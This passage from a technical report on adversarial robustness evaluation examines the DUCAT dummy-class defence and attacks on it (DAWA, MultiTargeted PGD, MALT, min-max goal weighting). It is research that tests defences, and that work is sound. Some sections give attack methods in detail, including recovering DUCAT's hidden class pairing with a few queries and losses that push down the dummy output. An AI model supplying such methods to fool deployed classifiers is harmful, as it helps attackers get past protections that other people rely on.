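DAWA can lower the outputs for both a label and its dummy only if the attacker knows which outputs form a pair. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker does not. Their attacker has the network's parameters and gradients and can see that it has $2C$ outputs, but lacks the rule that converts a dummy class back to a real one. Yu and colleagues build that rule into DAWA's loss and stopping test, and call the result a white-box evaluation. They do not discuss the assumption that the attacker lacks the rule, and Wang and colleagues wrote before DAWA existed.

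The disagreement affects what DAWA's results mean. Carlini and colleagues ask attackers to respect a defence's threat model, its stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. If a defence is claimed to be robust to one kind of change and an attack uses another, the result may be useful research, but it does not break the defence. By the same reasoning, if DUCAT's exclusion is fair, the 29.52% accuracy under DAWA-mt does not break DUCAT, because the attack falls outside its threat model.

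Wang and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that white-box access covers only the network, and that the conversion happens outside it. They also point out that the dummies need not follow the order of the real classes. The dummy for "cat" could be output 17 instead of 14, and the attacker would then have to work out the pairing by querying the system.

### Does white-box access end at the last layer?

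Wang and colleagues cite several early papers for a strict definition of white-box knowledge: the architecture, parameters, gradients and training dataset. Carlini and colleagues also describe white-box access at one point as complete knowledge of "the model and its parameters", but the evaluations they recommend require full knowledge of the underlying system.

They do allow a defender to keep some secrets, but only if the defender can easily replace a leaked secret and an attacker cannot extract any information about it by querying the system. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that the defender adds to the network's output after classification, because an attacker can find the vector by comparing the expected output with the observed one. This step takes place outside the network, as DUCAT's conversion does, so being outside the network is not enough to make a step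 a legitimate secret.

The argument from the network's computation also confuses whether software can differentiate a step with whether the attacker knows about it. Software can differentiate only the operations in the computation graph, so a step outside the graph gives the attacker no automatic gradient and is less convenient to attack. In ordinary classifiers, the list that maps output 4 to "cat" is also outside the graph, and evaluators do not hide it from the attacker.

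Wang and colleagues also treat the conversion from dummy to real classes inconsistently. They include it when they measure DUCAT's robustness, since an attacked cat image assigned to the dummy cat class counts as correct, but they do not allow the attacker to take it into account.

Levi and Kontorovich had faced the same question with their own doubled classes. They point out that a defender could switch from the maximum of each pair to the mean or median without retraining. But they report their main results against an attacker who always knows the exact rule in use, whom they consider unrealistically powerful. They also used AutoAttack to test the defense against an attacker who knows less. The table shows the remaining accuracy in percent, including for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

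| What the attacker knows | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network only | 50.31 | 23.16 | 56.60 |
| The network, and that some merging rule exists | 47.82 | 20.87 | 48.58 |
| The network and the exact rule | 40.08 | 18.17 | 40.49 |

If Levi and Kontorovich had tested only the attacker in the first row, they would have reported 5 to 16 points more robustness.

The attacker in the second row has to guess the rule, but there are few sensible guesses. For two numbers, the median is the mean, and the mean is half the sum, so all three put the classes in the same order. An attacker who tried every common rule would break at least as many pictures as one who used only the correct rule. The extra accuracy in the second row therefore depends on limiting how many rules the attacker can try. These experiments vary how the attacker merges each pair and do not test a secret pairing.

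### Attacking the whole system

Carlini and Wagner (2017) set an older precedent for including a defence's extra parts in the attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, they bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. One method added a single extra class to the network and trained the network to put all attacked pictures in that class. Others placed a separate detector beside the classifier.

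An attack on the classifier alone could produce a picture that the detector would catch. Carlini and Wagner therefore combined the two into one function with an extra output. If $z_1, \dots, z_N$ are the classifier's logits and $D$ is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags a picture, the combined function is

$$G_i = z_i \ \text{ for } i \le N, \qquad G_{N+1} = (D + 1)\,\max_j z_j$$

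Suppose the largest logit is 4. If $D$ is 0.5, the extra output is 6, which is the highest score, so the system has detected the attack. If $D$ is −0.5, the extra output is 2 and the system keeps the classifier's answer. The formula assumes that the largest logit is positive. A targeted attack on $G$ succeeds only if the target label scores higher than the other classes and the extra output, so it has to fool the classifier and the detector together.

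An attack that ends in one of DUCAT's extra outputs fails, just as a detected attack does, although DUCAT maps that output back to the right label instead of raising an alarm. Taking the maximum of each pair of outputs, as in the proposal for running AutoAttack on merged outputs, serves the same purpose for DUCAT as $G$ does for a detector, and is simpler because there is no second network.

### Could an attacker work out a shuffled pairing?

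An attacker can look up which labels belong together in the published version of DUCAT. Wang and colleagues' prediction formula and training algorithm both put the dummy for class $k$ at position $k + C$, and their code is public. A defender could shuffle these positions, but Wang and colleagues report no results for a shuffled network.

Neither they nor Yu and colleagues test whether an attacker could recover a shuffled pairing. The methods below are inferred from how DUCAT trains its networks and are untested.

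The simplest way to match each class with its dummy is to use unaltered pictures. An attacker with a copy of the network could run a few hundred cat pictures through it and average the probabilities. The dummy cat should have the second-highest average, since DUCAT trains the network to give it a quarter of the probability for a clean cat picture. Wang and colleagues include the training dataset in their definition of white-box knowledge, so their attacker already has the labelled pictures. Ten classes can be paired with ten dummies in about 3.6 million ways, but the attacker would not need to search through them, because it could find each class's dummy separately.

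The attacker should also be able to work out the pairing from attacked pictures, by running ordinary untargeted PGD on the same cat pictures and counting which dummy output is most often the highest. DUCAT can recover the right label only if attacked cats tend to be classified as the dummy cat class, so the better the defence works against ordinary attacks, the clearer this count should be.

A defender could try to hide the first signal by putting no weight on the dummy for clean pictures. But that would bring back the toy version that collapsed under AutoAttack, and the second signal would remain.

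An attacker who can query the finished system needs no statistics. Using their own copy of the network, they could create an image that makes output 17 the largest, submit it and read the label that comes back. If the label is "cat", output 17 is the dummy cat. The image can look like anything, because its only purpose is to reveal the pairing. This takes one query per dummy, so ten for CIFAR-10 and a hundred for CIFAR-100. By comparison, Square Attack may use 5,000 queries on a single picture.

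Wang and colleagues concede that repeated queries could reveal the pairing, but they do not estimate how many it would take. If ten are enough, the pairing fails Carlini and colleagues' condition that queries must not reveal the secret. It formally meets their other condition, because a defender can reorder the outputs in moments. But reordering does not change how the outputs respond to cats, so the attacker could repeat the procedure.

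Once the attacker has recovered the pairing, DAWA would only need to look up the dummy for $y$ in the recovered list wherever it now uses $y + C$. The attack would then take the same steps as on an unshuffled network, and the results should match apart from differences due to the random starting points. A mistake in the list would affect only the classes involved. For example, if the attacker swapped the dummies for "cat" and "dog", the attack would use the wrong dummy for those two classes, which make up a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test set.

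Keeping secret which labels belong together could still slow down someone who has stolen the parameters but has no labelled pictures and cannot query the system. Wang and colleagues describe a much stronger attacker.

### The targeted attacks offered in reply

Carlini and colleagues expect anyone who proposes a defence to try adaptive attacks, which are designed around the details of that defence. They say that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, however strong the attacks are, because their designers tuned them against older defences. They also see no justification for assuming that the attacker is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their 2017 paper only to show that some detectors failed even against it, and they later regretted not making this purpose clear.

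Wang and colleagues' attacker is not unaware in this sense, since they can see the extra outputs. In the main experiments, though, PGD and AutoAttack ran with default settings, so the attacks were the same as those an attacker unaware of the dummy classes would have run.

Attempting an adaptive attack is not always enough either. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive evaluations (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). Levi and Kontorovich's experiments show how much the choice of attack matters. Several attacks that ignore the merging rule and work on the network's logits, probabilities or internal features still left accuracy between 84.5% and 86.8% after 500 iterations, about twice as high as under AutoAttack with the rule.

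Wang and colleagues tried one adaptive attack. Because the dummy is the easiest target for an untargeted attack, they gave the attack a different target, chosen at random from either the real classes or the dummies. This attacker can aim at a real class without knowing the pairing, because if the "dog" output becomes the largest for a picture of a cat, the system answers "dog" regardless of where the dummies are.

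The attacks used ten steps of PGD on CIFAR-10. The first three columns of results show the remaining accuracy. The last two, calculated from Wang and colleagues' figures, show roughly what share of the initially correctly classified pictures were misclassified after the attack on a real class.

| Training | Ordinary network, real target | DUCAT, real target | DUCAT, dummy target | Broken, ordinary | Broken, DUCAT |
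|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 73.02 | 70.23 | 70.77 | 12% | 21% |
| TRADES | 72.68 | 73.63 | 73.32 | 9% | 5% |
| MART | 70.48 | 73.87 | 72.89 | 10% | 8% |
| Consistency-AT | 74.26 | 72.41 | 72.80 | 11% | 19% |

The four DUCAT networks averaged about 72.5% accuracy under the targeted attacks and 60.75% under untargeted PGD with the same number of steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks are not a serious danger to DUCAT and that a real attacker would do better with an untargeted attack.

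The results on ordinary networks show why this test cannot support that conclusion. The ordinary PGD-AT network kept 73.02% accuracy under the targeted attack but only 46.74% under AutoAttack. The test therefore missed successful attacks on at least 26 of every 100 pictures, even though this network has no dummy classes. A target picked at random from nine wrong classes will often be a poor one, and ten steps leave little time to reach it.

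The DUCAT networks were on average 8 points more accurate than the ordinary ones under untargeted PGD, but that advantage disappeared under the attack on a real class, with 72.54% for DUCAT and 72.61% for the ordinary networks. Adding DUCAT to PGD-AT or Consistency-AT nearly doubled the share of pictures that the attack broke.

With MART, DUCAT slightly reduced that share. This fits the later results, where the targeted test and DAWA-mt rank the three DUCAT networks that Yu and colleagues attacked on CIFAR-10 in the same order. Three networks are too few to establish a pattern, but DUCAT's own appendix seems to have contained a faint sign of the weakness that DAWA later exposed.

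Switching from untargeted to targeted PGD raised accuracy by 19.92 points on the ordinary networks but by only 11.74 on the DUCAT networks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller increase may mean that a more advanced targeted attack could weaken DUCAT.

Such an attack could stay within their threat model. It would target each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with a hundred steps instead of ten, and a picture would count as broken only when a real class other than the true one has the highest output. The attacker would not need to know the pairing, so the result would show how much of DUCAT's weakness remains when the conversion rule stays secret. DAWA-mt's targeted runs do not measure this, because they raise a wrong class together with its dummy and so rely on the rule.

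## When is it better to attack the labels one at a time?

An ordinary untargeted attack raises the score of whichever wrong label is currently closest to the true one, even if that score can never exceed the true label's. An attacker can avoid this by targeting each wrong label in a separate run. Gowal and colleagues proposed this method in 2019 as MultiTargeted, for classifiers without dummy classes. It works best when the attack can reach only a few wrong labels and the network behaves almost linearly around the image.

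### One target label per restart

MultiTargeted is PGD with a loss that changes at every restart. If $t$ is the target label of the current run, the attack maximises

$$L_t = z_t - z_y$$

With ten labels, nine restarts are enough to target every wrong label once. When there are many labels, the attacker can target just the $T$ wrong labels with the highest logits.

The one-dimensional example from the start of this report, in which ordinary PGD succeeds from half of its starting points, shows the benefit. Let A be the true label, and let $\delta$ be the change to a single input value, which may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The following numbers reproduce the situation:

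$$z_B - z_A = -1 + 0.8\,\delta, \qquad z_C - z_A = -1 - 1.5\,\delta$$

B is still 0.2 behind A at the right end, where $\delta = 1$, but C is 0.5 ahead of A at the left end. So the classifier can mistake A only for C, and only near the left end.

The margin loss follows whichever wrong label is closer, which is B on the right half and C on the left half. A run that starts at 0.3 therefore moves right and stops at the edge with the prediction still correct. More steps would not help, because the gradient there still points right. A run that starts at −0.3 moves left and succeeds. With two restarts, ordinary PGD succeeds 75% of the time. MultiTargeted always succeeds with two runs, because although the run that targets B fails, the run that targets C moves left from every starting point.

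In a harder version of the example, B is the closer rival almost everywhere, and two ordinary restarts succeed only 25% of the time, so about 13% of the starting points lead to the wrong answer.

To see how often this happens, Gowal and colleagues drew a million random linear classifiers, each with one input value and three labels. Where a successful attack existed, ordinary PGD with two restarts found it 96.16% of the time and MultiTargeted always did. PGD failed only when exactly one wrong label was reachable, and it succeeded in 92.39% of those cases. They must therefore have made up about half of the cases where an attack existed.

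PGD never failed when both wrong labels were reachable. If they can be reached at opposite ends, every start leads to a wrong label. If they can be reached at the same end, both logit differences rise toward that end, so every start leads there.

With more labels, ordinary PGD did worse as the number of reachable wrong labels fell. Gowal and colleagues say that having few reachable labels is the hallmark of a good classifier, so ordinary PGD may be least reliable on the networks that look most robust.

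### A guarantee for linear networks

Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted finds the best possible attack within $C - 1$ restarts, where $C$ is the number of labels, if the logits are linear functions of the picture throughout the allowed range and that range is convex. A range is convex if the straight line between any two allowed pictures stays inside it, which is true of the usual $\ell_\infty$ range.

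The proof rests on the fact that a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. On a convex range it has no false peaks, so gradient ascent reaches the highest value of $z_t - z_y$ from any start. The attacker wants the highest margin that any wrong label can reach, and the order of the two maximizations does not matter:

$$\max_{x}\ \max_{t \neq y}\,(z_t - z_y) \;=\; \max_{t \neq y}\ \max_{x}\,(z_t - z_y)$$

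MultiTargeted computes the right side one target at a time. If the result is positive, one of the runs has found a misclassified picture.

Ordinary PGD tries to maximize the inner maximum on the left side directly. The maximum of several linear functions is convex, so it can have a minimum in the middle of the allowed region and separate local maxima at the edges. The starting point then determines which local maximum the attack reaches. Cross-entropy has the same problem in a linear classifier because it is also convex there.

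In a deep network, $z_t - z_y$ can also have false peaks, and a single run per target may end on one. This can happen even when the set of logits the attack can produce is convex, although Gowal and colleagues suggest that the argument still holds under that condition, since the last layer of a network is usually linear. For example, if a network has two logits that always add up to zero, the logit pairs it can produce lie on a line segment, which is convex. The logit difference may still rise and fall many times as the picture changes, and an attack on the pixels can get stuck on any of those peaks.

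MultiTargeted can fail when the range is non-convex, even if the classifier is linear. Gowal and colleagues construct an example with two input values in which the margin loss leads to the best attack from more starting points than MultiTargeted's losses do. Moving the input slightly reverses the advantage.

### Opposite results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

In the 2019 experiments, both methods used the same number of gradient steps. On CIFAR-10, PGD had 180 restarts of 1,000 steps, and MultiTargeted had 20 such restarts for each of nine targets. On MNIST, both had ten times as many restarts. Gowal and colleagues searched for the best PGD settings on each network but kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed, which should have favoured PGD. The table shows the remaining accuracy in percent.

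| Network | PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51 | 44.05 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70 | 53.07 |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 88.21 | 88.43 |

In the first row, MultiTargeted succeeded on 46 more of the 10,000 test pictures than PGD did. The gain is small, but PGD could not match it with more restarts because its results had stopped improving. On the CIFAR-10 networks, a single restart per target was more effective than hundreds of ordinary restarts. On MNIST, however, PGD succeeded on 22 more pictures than MultiTargeted.

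The choice of attack also affected a comparison between defences. An ImageNet network with extra layers meant to remove adversarial noise looked more robust than the standard version under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

Gowal and colleagues attribute the reversal on MNIST to differences in how close the networks are to linear. They computed the gradient of each logit at a hundred random points in the allowed range around a test picture. In a linear network, a logit's gradient would be the same at every point. The CIFAR-10 networks were closer to linear, since their gradients were concentrated in fewer directions than those of the main MNIST networks. On a less linear network each loss has more false peaks, so it may be better to use all the restarts on one loss than to divide them among nine.

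They checked this on three MNIST networks, again with 1,000 steps per run:

| MNIST network | PGD, 180 runs | MultiTargeted, 180 runs | MultiTargeted, 1,620 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 88.49 | 88.89 | 88.45 |
| Gowal and colleagues, similar size | 91.98 | 92.96 | 92.05 |
| Gowal and colleagues, smaller | 74.13 | 73.56 | 73.11 |

MultiTargeted won with equal compute only on the smaller network, which was also the closest to linear. On the other two networks, it needed nine times as many runs to tie. This fits the explanation, but the smaller network was also much less robust, so results from three networks are not enough to show that linearity made the difference.

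Croce and Hein later found the same split with Auto-PGD and the DLR loss. Targeted attacks were stronger in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, whereas untargeted attacks were stronger on six of nine MNIST networks. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 46.03% under the untargeted attack and 44.28% under the targeted one. The gap was much larger for feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, two of the defences with imbalanced gradients, where the targeted attack lowered accuracy by almost 12 points more than the untargeted one. Part of the advantage may come from extra computation, since each targeted attack had nine runs and each untargeted one had five.

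Better untargeted attacks have since narrowed the gap. Xie and colleagues developed one that came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all ten CIFAR-10 networks they tested. They then combined it with each of 16 other attacks. The best partner was always a version of Auto-PGD with nine targets, which lowered accuracy by a further 0.52 points on one network and by 0.05 to 0.23 points on the others. These targeted partners had an advantage because they ran for nine times as many steps as the untargeted ones. Still, they found some failures that a strong untargeted attack missed.

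### Choosing the targets

Trying every wrong label is practical with ten labels, but on ImageNet it would take 999 runs per picture. AutoAttack instead targets the nine wrong labels with the highest logits. This ranking does not account for how quickly each logit can change.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, divide the logit gap by the size of the gradient difference:

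$$d_t = \frac{z_y - z_t}{\lVert \nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y \rVert}$$

The numerator is how far label $t$'s logit is behind, and the denominator is how fast that gap can shrink. If B's logit is 2 behind and its gradient difference has size 1, its distance is 2. If C's logit is 3 behind and its gradient difference has size 3, its distance is 1, so C is the better target despite its lower logit.

For a linear classifier, Melamed and colleagues prove that the label with the smallest $d_t$ needs the smallest change to the picture, measured by Euclidean distance. Their experiments instead limit how much each colour value can change. By the same reasoning, the gradient difference would then be measured by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which could rank the labels slightly differently.

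MALT calculates this score for the 100 wrong labels with the highest logits and runs Auto-PGD against the nine with the best scores. MALT succeeded on two ImageNet images that AutoAttack failed to break by targeting the labels ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

Such cases are rare. On four CIFAR-100 networks, MALT left accuracy between 0 and 0.07 percentage points lower than AutoAttack. On five ImageNet networks, the difference was 0.02 to 0.06 points, or one to three of 5,000 images. MALT also succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, using only one kind of attack, so its main advantage is a shorter running time. On CIFAR-10, ranking the labels would matter even less, because nine runs already cover every wrong label.

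The score is only as accurate as the linear approximation it relies on. Melamed and colleagues measured how much a network's gradient changes between the original picture and the edge of the allowed range. It changed little in random directions and more in the direction an attack would take. They also noticed that the logits looked less linear for a picture that was hard to attack, so the ranking may be least reliable where choosing a good target matters most. FAB and an older attack, DeepFool, recompute the linear estimate at every step. This keeps the estimate current, but their untargeted versions need a gradient for every label at each step.

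An attacker without access to gradients can choose a target by watching the scores. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) run an untargeted attack for a few iterations, then target the highest-scoring wrong label until the attack succeeds or runs out of queries. They tested this on two random-search attacks, SimBA and Square Attack. SimBA adds one small wave pattern at a time and keeps it if the true label's probability falls. Square Attack changes random square patches, and they ran it with cross-entropy instead of its usual margin loss.

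The table shows how many of 100 ImageNet pictures each attack made ResNet-50, a network without adversarial training, misclassify. The "known target" is the label that an untargeted run eventually reached.

| Attack | Untargeted | Opportunistic target | Known target | Random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 43 | 70 | 70 | 14 |
| Square Attack, cross-entropy | 81 | 94 | 95 | 53 |

A random target was much worse than no target, so the gain came from choosing a suitable label and not merely from sticking to one. Watching the attack before choosing added little. In a longer test, SimBA succeeded on 79% of pictures when it aimed from the start at the strongest wrong label on the unaltered picture, and on 80% with the opportunistic method. Square Attack succeeded on 96% with either method. Waiting five iterations before choosing the label raised the Square Attack figure to 99%.

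The method did not improve Square Attack with the margin loss, which already follows the leading wrong label at every step. It also did not help on two adversarially trained networks, where the attack on nearly every image either succeeded easily within 100 iterations or could not succeed within the budget, whatever the target. Robustness tests usually use such networks, where the benefit of targeted attacks probably comes from trying several labels, as MultiTargeted does, rather than from committing early to one.

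### Why targeting can still end in the dummy class

In a DUCAT network, all three ways of choosing a target tend to pick the wrong one. The true label's dummy usually starts as the second-highest output, so it comes first in a ranking by logit. Its small gap to the true label probably puts it near the top of MALT's ranking too. Opportunistic Target Selection would usually select the dummy and keep it as the target. An attacker who knows the pairing can remove the dummy from the list of targets, but with some losses the dummy may still become the highest output.

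Take the earlier attack that changed the logits of the true label, its dummy and a wrong class from 5, 3 and 2 to 2.5, 4 and 3.5. If the wrong class was the target, MultiTargeted's loss rose from −3 to 1, which in an ordinary classifier would mean success. But the dummy is still 0.5 ahead of the target, so the system gives the right answer. The next step depends on the loss:

| Loss to maximise | Push on true label | Push on dummy | Push on target |
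|---|---|---|---|
| Target minus true label | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Log-probability of target | −0.12 | −0.55 | +0.67 |
| Target minus strongest other output | 0 | −1 | +1 |

MultiTargeted's loss, in the first row, does nothing to lower the dummy. The other two losses lower it without using the pairing, because they treat every output except the target as a competitor.

AutoAttack's targeted loss can even raise the dummy. With $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(3)}$ and $z_{(4)}$ as the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits, it is

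$$L = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - (z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})/2}$$

Croce and Hein average two logits in the denominator because the untargeted version's denominator would make the loss constant when the target is third. Suppose the dummy's logit is 4, the true label's 3, the target's 2 and the next output's 0. The loss is −0.33. If the dummy's logit alone rises to 5, the loss improves to −0.25, although the target is further below the top logit. This loss starts to push a leading dummy down only after the target overtakes the true label.

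The guarantee for linear networks does not solve the problem either. Suppose a single input value may change by up to 1 in either direction, and

$$z_t - z_y = -0.2 + \delta, \qquad z_t - z_d = 0.5 - \delta$$

The target beats both members of the pair when $\delta$ is between 0.2 and 0.5. MultiTargeted's loss keeps rising past that range until $\delta = 1$, where the dummy is 0.5 ahead of the target. Checking the system's answer at every step might detect a success within the range, but a step longer than 0.3 can skip the range entirely.

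The proof can be repaired by changing the loss to the one in the table's last row:

$$L_t = z_t - \max_{i \neq t} z_i$$

Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack already used a loss of this form. In the example with one input value, the loss peaks at $\delta = 0.35$, inside the successful region, if no other output interferes. In a linear network, this loss is the smallest of several linear functions, so it is concave and any local maximum is also the global maximum. Gradient ascent with suitably shrinking steps can therefore find the maximum from any start, although PGD's signed steps may stall where two competitors tie. Running the attack once for each output outside the true pair (18 runs for CIFAR-10) would be enough to find an attack if one exists. An attacker who does not know the pairing could target all 19 outputs other than the true label and ignore the run aimed at the true label's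 dummy. Nobody has reported testing this on DUCAT, and a real network would not be exactly linear.

The DAWA-mt results suggest that targeting labels separately helps once the loss also accounts for the dummy. Yu and colleagues' targeted runs lowered accuracy by a further 0.8 to 6.0 points on the six networks, but DAWA-mt used ten times as many iterations as DAWA. Ten untargeted runs of DAWA from different starting points would show how much of that gain comes from the targets.

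## What other rules set the weights, and what can replace weights?

An attack on a DUCAT network must meet two goals, beating the true label and beating its dummy, but it can use any wrong output to do so. With $d$ for the dummy, the condition for success is

$$\max_{t \notin \{y,d\}}\ \min_{j \in \{y,d\}}\ (z_t - z_j) > 0$$

When an attack must meet every goal, the goal furthest from success should get more weight, because progress on the others can't make up for missing it. When any one goal is enough, the easiest should get more weight. Suppose the true label has a logit of 5, its dummy 3, "dog" 2 and "ship" 0. The attack has to beat both the true label and its dummy, so most of the downward push should go to the true label, which has the higher logit. Any wrong label will do, so most of the upward push should go to "dog", which is the closest.

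A softmax of the logits works for both labels to avoid and target labels. A high logit makes a label to avoid harder to beat and means a target label is closer to success, so the label with the highest logit should get the most weight in both cases. Cross-entropy on the merged class already weights labels this way. In the example, 88% of its downward push goes to the true label and 88% of its upward push goes to "dog".

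### Weights from a min-max problem

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, a different team from the one behind DUCAT, give a rule for any number of goals that an attack must meet together. In their main example, one altered picture has to fool $K$ networks. Let $F_i(\delta)$ be a loss that is low when the change $\delta$ fools network $i$. The attack then solves

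$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i F_i(\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert w - 1/K \rVert^2$$

where the weights $w$ lie on the probability simplex, meaning that none is negative and they add up to 1. The picture changes to lower the weighted loss and the weights change to raise it, so weight moves to the networks that are hardest to fool.

Without the last term, the largest loss would get all the weight, as in DAWA's hard switch. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that this makes the procedure unstable and neglects the other goals. The last term penalises weights that are far from equal, and a very large $\gamma$ makes them all $1/K$. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) studied a similar problem as a zero-sum game, in which an adversary adds noise and a learner picks a classifier. In that view, the weights are the learner's probabilities of picking each classifier.

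With two goals, the best weight on the first is $\tfrac12 + (F_1 - F_2)/(2\gamma)$, clipped to $[0, 1]$. If the losses $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the margins of the true label and its dummy over the strongest wrong output, their difference is $z_y - z_d$, the same gap that sets DAWA's weight. The table compares the two rules with $\gamma = 2$, which gives both the same slope at a gap of zero.

| True logit minus dummy logit | DAWA, c = 1 | Min-max, γ = 2 |
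|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Replacing the squared penalty with a reward of $H(w)/c$, where $H(w)$ is the entropy of the weights, gives exactly DAWA's logistic curve, so that curve also solves a min-max problem.

In practice, the min-max attack does not jump to the best weights. It alternates one PGD step on the picture with one small step on the weights:

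$$w \leftarrow \Pi\big(w + \beta\,[F(\delta) - \gamma\,(w - 1/K)]\big)$$

Here $\Pi$ returns the weights to the simplex, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend setting $\beta$ to 1 divided by the number of iterations. If two losses are 3 and 1, the weights start equal and the attack has 50 iterations, the weights after one step are 0.52 and 0.48. Changing the weights this slowly guards against oscillation, but it could hurt an attack on a label and its dummy, which may swap places within a few steps. DAWA instead recalculates its weight from scratch each time.

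Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on four networks for MNIST and four for CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of altered pictures that fooled all four networks.

| Weights | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 48.17 | 73.29 |
| Set by hand, more for the more robust networks | 74.34 | 73.45 |
| Fixed at the averages that min-max settled on | 77.84 | 81.04 |
| Min-max | 90.16 | 84.36 |

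On MNIST, the attack with equal weights fooled two networks almost every time but left the other two with 41% and 35% accuracy. Min-max weights cut those figures to 7% and 6%, and the first two networks gained less than 1.5 points of accuracy. The extra work made the attack 1.31 times slower than averaging.

The DAWA experiments lack a baseline like the third row. On both datasets, well-chosen fixed weights gave about 70% of the gain over equal weights. Part of the remaining 30% may come from giving each picture its own weights rather than from changing the weights during a run, because the fixed weights were averages over many pictures.

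For smooth losses, the procedure also provably approaches a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ iterations. But a stationary point need not be a successful attack. The margin loss used in the experiments also has a kink wherever the strongest rival changes, so the proof does not cover it.

### Goals on different scales

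Moving weight to the largest loss makes sense only if the losses are comparable. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2023) attacked four adversarially trained networks with different architectures and found no clear link between a network's cross-entropy loss and how easily it was fooled. This is less of a problem for DAWA, because its two labels belong to the same network and it compares their logits directly.

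Min-max weights can also favor a goal that the attack can't reach. Bui and colleagues looked for a single change that would fool a classifier on every picture in a group from CIFAR-10. With four pictures per group, min-max weights raised the average success rate from 37.52% to 50.13%. With twenty, they lowered it from 24.31% to 14.73%, presumably because they favored pictures that the attack could not change enough. Favoring an unreachable label doesn't lower the success rate of an attack on a dummy pair, since that attack fails anyway if it can't beat both labels.

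A different approach sets the weights from the gradients. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which Bui and colleagues take as their starting point, chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w}\ \Big\lVert \sum_i w_i \nabla f_i \Big\rVert^2$$

A small enough step along the result raises every loss $f_i$, unless the result is zero. But the rule gives small gradients large weights. If two gradients are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 3, the shorter one gets a weight of 0.9. In the test with four architectures, one network had an average gradient length of about 1, against 4 to 7 for the others, and the rule gave it 53% of the weight. The attack fooled that network most often, but it fooled all four at once less often than the attack with equal weights did.

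Bui and colleagues' remedy is to check which goals the attack has already met. They add a penalty on the weights of those goals:

$$\Omega(w) = \sum_{i\ \text{met}} w_i^2 + \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{i\ \text{met}} w_i\Big)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of goals still unmet. The attack reconsiders the weights at every iteration, so a goal regains weight if the picture stops fooling that network. The table shows how often each rule fooled all four CIFAR-10 networks, in percent, after 100 steps.

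| Weights | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 28.21 | 26.37 |
| Min-max | 35.75 | 27.53 |
| Shortest combined gradient | 25.16 | 18.87 |
| Shortest combined gradient, with penalty on met goals | 38.01 | 30.65 |

Bui and colleagues also tested four networks with the same architecture, whose gradients were more similar in size. The unpenalised rule had a success rate of 32.50% on these, compared with 28.17% for equal weights. This supports their explanation that a small gradient had dominated the mixed group. The penalty also helped with the same-architecture networks, raising success to 41.01%.

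Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, balance gradient sizes and progress at the same time. They attack self-driving networks that output a steering angle and an acceleration, and they want one small change to disturb both throughout a video. At each step, the weight $a_i$ of goal $i$ moves to reduce

$$\big|\,N_i - \bar{N}\,q_i^{10}\,\big|$$

where $N_i$ is the size of the goal's weighted gradient, $\bar{N}$ is the average of these sizes over the goals, and $q_i$ measures how far the goal lags behind. To get $q_i$, the attack divides the goal's current loss by its starting loss, then divides this ratio by the average ratio over the goals. Because of the power of 10, a goal with a ratio 10% above average should have a weighted gradient 2.6 times the average size.

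On one of the driving networks, these weights increased the average steering error from 22.2° with equal weights to 29.2°, while the acceleration error hardly changed, from 21.9 to 22.3 km/h. This supports adaptive weights for goals on different scales, but it is weaker evidence for using them on classifiers, where the attack has to cross a boundary and increasing the error beyond it doesn't help.

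### A group of acceptable targets

*Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who want any label from a chosen group. For example, an attacker might want a car to mistake a speed-limit sign for any sign that would make it turn. An untargeted attack could end on a label outside the group, while a targeted attack would aim for one label in the group when another might be easier to reach.

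A simple loss for this purpose is the log of group $T$'s total probability, $\log \sum_{t \in T} p_t$. It weights each label in $T$ by its share of that total, so the easiest target gets the most weight. DAWA's targeted variant would follow this rule if its weight came from the target pair's own logits.

Lin and colleagues propose two losses that cover a whole group of target labels. Compared with attacking each label separately, these losses had similar success rates and reduced computation by a factor of up to the number of target labels. However, attacking the labels together brings back the weakness of untargeted PGD, which can move toward a label it cannot reach.

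### Several losses for the same goal

Weights can also combine different surrogate losses for one label to avoid. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, use eight: cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR, a variant of cross-entropy and four formulas that earlier researchers found by automated search. Their attack works on $K$ candidate pictures at once and tries to find, for each loss, at least one candidate with a high value. It maximises

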